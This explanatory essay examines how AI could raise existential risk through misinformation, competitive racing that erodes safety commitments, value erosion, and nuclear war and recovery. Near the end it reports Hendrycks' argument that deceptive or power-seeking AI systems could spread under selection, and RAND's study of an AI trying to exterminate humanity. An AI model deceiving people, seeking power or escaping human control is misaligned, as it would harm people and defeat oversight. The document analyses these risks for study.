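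Warnings about deepfakes (realistic synthetic videos or recordings) can make the problem worse. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that these warnings made people more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos, but no better at spotting fakes. Teaching people to be suspicious is useful only if they can also check whether a video is real, for example through a news organisation they trust or a reliable record of where it came from.

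News organisations can also spread AI fakes by mistake. After a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in early 2026, mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress shared an AI-generated image of him on his knees with a gun pointed at his head, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. The fake image gave an excuse to people who wanted to doubt other evidence about the killing.

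AI-made images have also become common in political advertising. By early October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of American researchers, had counted almost 170 adverts that used AI, with about $80 million spent on them (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Salon, 2026). A later count in October found 220 adverts and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. These totals don't measure deception, because the adverts ranged from slightly improved pictures to images of politicians carrying pitchforks on the White House lawn. But many did not disclose that they used AI, and viewers who see enough of them may reasonably start to doubt genuine footage.

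### Reasons to expect little change

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. There is already far more false content online than anyone reads, and most people see little of it because they prefer mainstream sources. Those who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out, so producing more would make little difference. Better fakes add less than one might expect, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well. There was also no good evidence that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive.

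Later evidence supports much of this. Personal information barely helped the models in the 2025 experiments, and the fake accounts in the midterms seem to have attracted few views. But Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote mainly about content that someone has to push at an audience. Millions of people now go to chatbots for answers, so a lack of demand offers less protection when the chatbot is wrong or biased. Their argument is also a weaker response to the liar's dividend, which can arise when people know that fakes exist, even if they don't believe any particular one.

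AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The model could respond to the particular evidence that each person found convincing, which a leaflet cannot do. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that using chatbots increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

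AI can use the same method to talk people into conspiracy theories, as Costello and colleagues showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Corrections also depend on trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. If each party had its own chatbot, people might reject corrections from the other party's chatbot and accept flattering mistakes from their own.

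### From a misinformed public to a mishandled crisis

Dafoe worried that democracies that deliberate badly would be less likely to shape advanced AI competently. Extending that worry to crises in general is the weakest part of the argument, because the persuasion experiments measure opinions about taxes and candidates, not decisions in emergencies. As with great-power war, the effect on existential risk would depend on how much more likely AI made a society to mishandle a crisis and how much more dangerous the crisis would then be, and persuasion experiments cannot measure either.

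The COVID-19 pandemic offers some evidence about the link. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, notes that false claims about cures, face coverings and the origins of the virus made it harder to coordinate a public response. In an experiment by Loomba and colleagues (2021), seeing false claims about vaccines reduced the share of people who said they would definitely accept one by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they got vaccinated, and researchers showed them the claims, so they didn't come across them on their own.

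Exposure again made a large difference outside the laboratory. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that unflagged Facebook posts raising doubts about vaccines reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated about 46 times as much as posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Far more people saw the unflagged posts, many of which came from mainstream news outlets. One widely shared headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, and left readers to assume that the vaccine was responsible. AI trained to avoid false statements could still mislead people in this way.

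Small changes in behaviour can have large consequences. Imagine a disease that each infected person would pass to four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine that always works. If 76% of people take it, each case leads to 0.96 new cases on average (4 × 0.24), and the outbreak shrinks. If 74% take it, each case leads to 1.04, and the outbreak grows. A shift of two percentage points would decide whether the disease died out, but only because uptake was close to the 75% threshold. A government could also respond in other ways, such as closing schools.

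Distrust may matter more than any particular false belief. Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories and found that COVID-19 infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another more. Standard scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infection rates. Countries with high trust differ from others in many ways, so trust may not have caused the lower rates. Still, the study suggests that AI could do more harm to a pandemic response by making people doubt every official source than by persuading them of one false claim.

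During a war scare, leaders can check a fake video against intelligence that the public cannot see. A president who has established that an attack never happened might still face crowds demanding retaliation, which would make it politically harder to wait or negotiate. The crowds would also be hard to calm if they had learned to dismiss official evidence as fabricated. This seems plausible, but it requires leaders to fear public anger more than war.

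Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR [Global Catastrophic Risk] Cause Area?* that epistemic security could become inadequate even without getting much worse, because the level a society needs is rising. For example, people might have months to argue about a slow epidemic but only days to agree on how to contain an engineered one. In workshops, experts brought together by the British think tank Demos examined how bad information could worsen crises and delay the response. The crises were hypothetical (Tech Policy Press, *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*), so the workshops show how a response might fail but not how often it would.

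Decisions about AI may be especially vulnerable, because voters and legislators must judge technical claims they can't easily check, often from companies with a financial interest in the answer. Campaign money can also influence AI policy, even when voters have accurate information. The Standard reports that a political group backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, in a congressional primary. AI could make such campaigns cheaper and more persuasive, but it could also help voters examine their claims.

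## Does competition make developers and states give up safety and other values?

Even if voters and legislators understood AI well, the companies building it might take risks that they would avoid if they had no rivals. A company that spends an extra six months testing a model gives its rivals six months to overtake it. Value erosion, the last of Dafoe's five routes, begins with this pressure to compromise on safety and extends to other things people value.

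### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of the trade-off between safety and performance in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. If it fails, every team suffers a disaster.

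A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing less than s − 0.3, so its chance of success would be just under s − 0.3. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the laggard. Accepting defeat is at least as good as overtaking when

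s × (1 − e) ≥ s − 0.3, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3 ÷ e

The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity this is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. At half that enmity it is 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard doesn't overtake in either case, and the danger comes from the leader, which reduces safety so that the laggard has no reason to try.

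Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
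| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Without that information, it can't tell when a risk would be worth taking. Adding teams increases the danger throughout the table. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

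The result on information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome too. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead makes victory very likely, and is safer otherwise.

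Their historical example is the race for the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The American government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

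### What the race model omits

The teams in the model choose once and can't make agreements. They face no regulators, courts or customers, and only the winner can cause a disaster. They also know exactly how much danger each precaution removes, which real developers don't. Some of these simplifications make the model too optimistic. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's technology can also cause harm.

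Leaving out customers could make it too pessimistic. A business won't pay for an AI system that leaks its data or deletes its files, so some safety work makes a product more competitive. The trade-off between safety and competitiveness is sharpest for precautions against rare disasters, because customers hardly notice the precautions and the disasters would mostly harm other people.

The model also covers little of how competitors behave as their positions change. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, follows two states that can either deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile and capable laggard is more dangerous because it may use the technology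 while it is still behind.

People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make more unsafe choices. A game is only a rough guide to how a company with a board, lawyers and thousands of employees would behave, but the result suggests that calls for restraint will have the least effect on whoever is behind.

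### Can safer technology lead to riskier choices?

Better safety research can let developers be safer without slowing down, but they may use the improvement to go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how it works in a model by Trager and four co-authors, including Dafoe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a cautious system with a 10% chance of disaster or an ambitious one with a 30% chance. The cautious system earns 70 and the ambitious one 85 if no disaster happens, and either earns nothing if one does. On average, the cautious system earns 0.9 × 70 = 63 and the ambitious one 0.7 × 85 = 59.5, so the company chooses caution. A breakthrough then cuts both risks by two-thirds. The ambitious system now has a 10% chance of disaster and earns 76.5 on average, compared with about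 68 for the cautious one, so the company switches and the chance of disaster stays at 10%.

A company that was already releasing the most ambitious system it could build would have nothing riskier to switch to, so its risk would fall from 30% to 10%. In this model, safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when companies care least about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough could increase total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

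Competition seems more likely to cancel only part of the benefit of better safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies while AI is rapidly taking over AI research. In the model, making safety research more productive leads the companies to race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Helping the more careful developer does not reliably solve the problem either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines what happens when a government subsidises computing power for one of two competitors. Under many of the conditions it considers, the subsidy does more good when it goes to the competitor less worried about a disaster, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to keep up even without help. Subsidising a much more careful developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that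 is only somewhat more careful can be harmful.

### What developers promised and what they did

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest evidence that competition weakens promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this promise when it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that it didn't make sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

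In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far, since the new policy still commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports and provides for outside reviewers. But Anthropic dropped the promise that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage in a race.

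Other promises had exceptions from the start. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. Such clauses are reasonable for each company, because its own precautions achieve less if a rival has already released something just as dangerous. But they could also allow every other developer to weaken its safeguards after one careless release.

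Events later in 2026 fit the theory less well. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development.

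Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after a security incident, but Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

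The delay means giving up some work on capabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The race model describes almost exactly this trade-off between capabilities and safety, and Anthropic chose safety. However, the delay may last only six weeks, and smaller research projects have continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

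The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, agreeing to introduce internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in his model it would not slow the race.

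At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could make it harder for a company to hide a shortcut from its rivals, but only if someone publishes the audit findings, which the accord does not require.

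All of this is consistent with the race model, which allows for companies putting some effort into safety. A company with a lead can take some precautions without losing it, and a delay of a few weeks may do it little harm. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, although the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news that day may have helped. The model would be much harder to defend if a company kept waiting while a less careful rival overtook it, but that has not happened.

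### Why companies ask for rules that bind their rivals

Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that all developers complied. He proposed mandatory audits, limits on how quickly AI may improve itself, and a ban on training or deploying models above a certain capability without matching safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own essay the same day. They suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants common safety rules because more careful companies would otherwise lose to rivals that ignore the risks. OpenAI's proposal does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

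Gan's model suggests how much such rules might add. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race at full speed, a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three companies kept to the pace that was best for them jointly, the critical period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall to about 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the risk would still be 57%.

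The companies in this model race because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Gan finds that the prize matters more when the danger is high. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the danger to others that companies don't count explains slightly more of the difference on average. The exact figures deserve little weight because they describe an illustrative scenario. They also depend heavily on the premise that Dafoe's argument sets aside, since the catastrophe is mainly a loss of control over AI.

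The companies also have self-interested reasons to want rules. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Semafor's Reed Albergotti has argued that slowing down suits the leading companies because each new model costs far more than the last. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts Sacks's accusation. He thinks that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

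A slowdown agreed between companies could also be illegal, since competition law forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that harm customers. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Gan distinguishes agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that set the pace would avoid much of the problem, but it might not win over the whole industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that AI needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did.

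### Should a company or country race?

People who favour racing often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with the following payoffs, with side A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
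|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The case for racing rests on the assumptions that AGI will come soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters also argue that faster development brings medical and economic benefits sooner, and that slowing down might delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work.

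Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is not in the winner's own interest, because it would leave less time for caution and make several catastrophes more likely, including preventive war and loss of control over the AI. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, the payoffs in the table are wrong.

Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. If a side knows its rival will hold back, it should now do the same, because 3 is more than 2.5. If it knows its rival will race, that side should still race, because 1 is more than 0. When it is unsure, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The two sides would no longer be bound to race, but they would need to trust each other to hold back.

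*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes what makes such trust easier. Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they have more to gain from succeeding together, more to lose if they all cut corners, and less to lose if one of them is cheated. They are also more likely to cooperate when cheating brings little advantage and they expect the others to cooperate. Joint research and outside oversight can improve several of these conditions. For example, an auditor who discovers a shortcut within weeks reduces both the cheat's gain and the harm to everyone else.

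*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a similar bargain that states could make, in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology. Both states can prefer this deal to a race, even if no one enforces it. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the deal works only for some sizes of lead. The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons.

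The most common objection to holding back alone is that it hands the lead to someone less careful. Another invented example shows a case where this objection is right. A careful company has a 60% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its careless rival has a 40% chance of causing one if it wins instead. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. If the careful company slows down, its own risk might fall to 5%, but its chance of winning might fall to 30%. The total risk would then rise to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%.

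That calculation assumes the rival behaves as before. The rival might take more care under less competitive pressure. If its risk fell from 40% to 25%, the total would be 19%, lower than at the start. In Gan's model the rivals do slow down somewhat, but the companies are identical, so the model can't show what a careless one would do. Much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint is about how rivals would respond, and there is very little evidence on that. Anthropic's delay may provide some if its competitors follow or speed up.

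The objection is also easy to abuse, because every company can believe it is the careful one and every government can believe the same of its country. If they all speed up development to keep AI out of worse hands, they end up in the race they said they wanted to avoid.

### From safety to everything else that costs performance

Competitors might give up safety and any other value that makes them weaker, as long as the strongest competitors spread and nobody can enforce limits. A company might collect more private data because its rivals do, or a state might reduce human control of its weapons to react faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of human control driven by the same pressure.

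Even a small disadvantage can matter if it lasts long enough. In an example, again with invented numbers, 99% of an economy belongs to firms that respect some value and grow by 3% a year, and the other 1% belongs to firms that ignore it and grow by 5%. After a century the first group would still own about 94% of the economy. But even if no firm changed its mind about the value, the two groups would be equal after about 240 years, and after 500 the first would own less than 1%. If AI sped up growth so that the rates were 30% and 50%, the groups would be equal after about 32 years.

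The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its extreme in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people could exist as software and copy themselves. Those who spent no time on humour, love or games could use all their resources to make more copies, so they would eventually outnumber the rest. In another of his scenarios, minds become more efficient by replacing their parts with standard modules until nothing conscious remains. The economy could keep growing and producing advanced technology, but there would be nobody to enjoy it.

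Robin Hanson describes a less bleak version in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Because a good worker could be copied cheaply, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of the computers. Most copies would descend from a few exceptionally productive people and spend most of their waking hours working. Hanson expected many of them to find their lives worthwhile, partly because competition would favour copies that liked their work. Whether this counts as value erosion depends on whether contentment matters more than leisure and variety.

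Neither scenario involves present-day AI. Dan Hendrycks made a more direct argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs traits that vary, can be passed on and affect success. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the others. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to favour systems that act with little supervision, and worries that deceptive or power-seeking systems could spread. Selection can work on systems that don't plan, but his worst outcomes involve AI agents that act against human interests, which comes close to assuming superhuman agency.

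### What could stop value erosion?

Competition has often coexisted with values that seem costly. Many rich countries banned child labour and shortened the working day while their companies competed fiercely. They did this partly through laws that applied to every employer, so no factory lost business to a domestic rival that employed children. Some values also bring in enough money to cover their cost. A company that treats its staff well may attract better staff, and competition will then protect that value.

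Such laws are harder to enforce between countries because production can move to places without them. Still, countries have enforced shared limits when the costs were modest and cheating was visible. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was easier because industry had found substitutes. Limits on AI would be harder to check, and the advantage from breaking them could be much larger.

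Abundance could also help. If AI made the economy a hundred times richer, people could spend a great deal on things that don't make them more competitive and still live very well. Losing a race would also matter less to someone who was already secure. But if competitors can copy themselves freely, as in Hanson's scenario, their numbers may grow until they have used up the extra wealth. Abundance would then last only if something limited the copying.

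People with other values could also compete as hard as everyone else and pursue those values later. Paul Christiano similarly argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that people can often imitate whatever strategy gives others long-term influence. For example, a society might work and invest like its most ruthless rival for a century, then spend its share of the world's wealth on what it cares about. This wouldn't protect values that people can't postpone. A country that gave up democracy to compete might have no voters left to bring it back, and one that gave up safety might not survive until the competition ended.

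A dominant actor could stop the competition. Bostrom called this a singleton, a single authority at the highest level that nobody else can challenge, and thought it might be the only reliable protection in his scenarios. It could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship. But it would protect its own values, and a dictator's might be worse than those that survived the competition. It would need only enough power to enforce a few rules, such as a limit on copying or a minimum standard of safety, and could leave people and countries to compete over everything else.

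## Could any of these harms end humanity or limit its future for good?

A dictator who ended competition by force could ruin millions of lives without causing an existential catastrophe. So could a nuclear war, or the collapse of a democracy whose citizens no longer agreed on basic facts. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, but neither destroyed humanity's long-term potential. Even if AI makes such harms more likely, each of Dafoe's routes therefore leads to existential catastrophe only if something stops people from recovering.

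### Three layers of defence

Very few disasters could kill everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes this to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. An engineered virus, for example, could cause extinction only if nobody prevented its release and governments failed to contain it. It would also have to reach submarine crews and remote islands, or leave the survivors unable to carry on.

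The chance that a particular threat causes extinction is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails if prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails if both have failed. The table uses invented numbers for a pandemic threat.

| | Prevention fails (c) | Response fails (g) | Resilience fails (e) | Extinction (p) |
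|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.02% |
| War weakens prevention only | 15% | 20% | 1% | 0.03% |
| War weakens all three layers | 15% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.07% |

In the last row, each layer is 1.5 times as likely to fail, and the chance of extinction more than triples. A great-power war could plausibly have this effect, because it might revive biological weapons programmes, stop rivals from sharing information about an outbreak and use up food stocks. Even then, the risk in the table stays below one in a thousand, because humanity would survive 98.5% of the global catastrophes.

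Halving any one of the three chances would halve the risk of extinction, so using AI to develop vaccines faster could offset some of this damage.

One disaster can also disable the defences against another. In 1977, a terrorist bomb at another airport forced many flights to divert to Tenerife. The congestion stopped planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the accident to show how a global catastrophe that humanity could survive might leave it unable to survive the next one.

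The formula doesn't account for measures that strengthen one layer but weaken another. For example, travel restrictions can slow an epidemic but also delay research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction, not permanent dictatorship.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear war could threaten people far from the fighting through nuclear winter, a period of cold and darkness caused by smoke. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how this could happen. The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by wrecking buildings. If enough burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm that carries soot high into the air.

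The effects depend on how high the soot rises. Rain and other processes remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can last for years and spread around the world. The soot blocks sunlight, so the land cools and rainfall patterns change. Harvests could then fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

*Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many people might starve. It combines climate simulations with models of major crops and ocean fish, and considers six hypothetical wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The table shows four of them. The first three are between India and Pakistan, and in the last the United States and its allies fight Russia.

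| Weapons used | Soot, in million tonnes | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The weapons in the two larger wars are also more powerful. In the largest war, global calorie production would fall by about 90% within roughly four years, according to Common Dreams' *Full Scale Nuclear War Between US and Russia* (2022). The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that survivors get just enough to live on. Xia and colleagues expected measures such as wasting less food to make little difference. But even in their worst case, more than a billion people would still be alive after two years.

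Other scientists doubt that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 weapons. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But most of it never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather removed it fairly quickly. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

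Robock and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation too early. The Los Alamos scientists defended their results. Their study did not model a war between the United States and Russia, which would burn many more cities, so it gives more reason to doubt the famine estimate for the smallest war than the estimate for the largest.

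The National Academies did not settle the argument. Their committee ran no simulations of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. It also found that some had assumed countries would use their whole arsenals, though it thought about half was more likely. Its largest scenario for future research has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the largest war Xia and colleagues considered.

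The committee thought the greatest uncertainties were how cities would burn and how societies would react. Errors can multiply. If estimates of the soot produced and the share reaching the stratosphere could each be three times too high, the combined estimate could be nine times too high. The committee recommended that research teams compare results from different models running the same scenarios. Until they do, a famine that kills billions is a serious possibility, but there is little reason to trust a precise death toll.

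### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether an AI system trying to exterminate humanity could succeed with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. The researchers thought such a system might succeed with specially designed pathogens or extremely powerful greenhouse gases, though either would be very difficult. It would probably fail with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.

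Michael Vermeer, who led the study, gave the reasons in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if the AI system aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation.

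RAND assumed that every warhead would explode, so its conclusion applies even more strongly to a war started by mistake, in which leaders would probably use fewer weapons and wouldn't be trying to kill every survivor. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though they expect it to severely weaken the world's response to other threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* is much more pessimistic. It describes a nuclear winter of ten years or more that would starve most people and animals, but still calls extinction debatable.

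These judgments are about existing arsenals, but AI could change what countries can build. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argued that AI and robotics could lower the cost of warheads and make economies much larger, so future arsenals might be many times bigger. Countries in an all-out war might also release biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed for that purpose, or send swarms of drones after people in bunkers. Together, these weapons could kill people who would have survived any one of them. This is speculative, but it is a more plausible way for AI to make nuclear war cause extinction than by making countries more likely to use today's arsenals.

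### Would civilisation recover?

RAND counted only human extinction. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which people never recover, so a war could qualify even if millions survived. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a war might destroy so much that the survivors never regained advanced technology and were later killed by a disaster that a modern society could easily have prevented. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open and important question.

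There are good reasons to expect recovery. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Survivors would have books, tools and metal from ruined cities, which the first farmers lacked. Agriculture and cities also arose independently in several parts of the world, so they don't seem to require extraordinary luck.

But the survivors would face some problems that their ancestors did not. People have already used up much of the easiest coal and oil to reach, which could slow a second industrial revolution. Modern medicine, electronics and fertiliser also depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, so a manual would be of limited use to a small group without the right materials. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, so there is no close historical precedent. Epidemics killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans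 arrived, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. Many peoples survived, but European conquest makes it impossible to know how their societies would have recovered on their own.

Recovery could take a long time and still be complete. Suppose only one person in 10,000 survived, or about 800,000 people, and their numbers then grew by 0.5% a year. They would reach eight billion after about 1,850 years. If each century of rebuilding carried a 1% risk of a final disaster, the chance of one striking before then would be about 17%. At 0.1% a century, it would be less than 2%. So a slow recovery is dangerous mainly if the survivors are much more vulnerable than people are now. These numbers are invented, and a real population would not grow at a constant rate.

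Preparation could prevent some of the collapse. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes diets of foods that people could produce with much less sunlight, which could keep people alive after the largest war in the table. The diets meet most nutritional needs, but nobody knows how much industry and trade would survive to produce and deliver the food.

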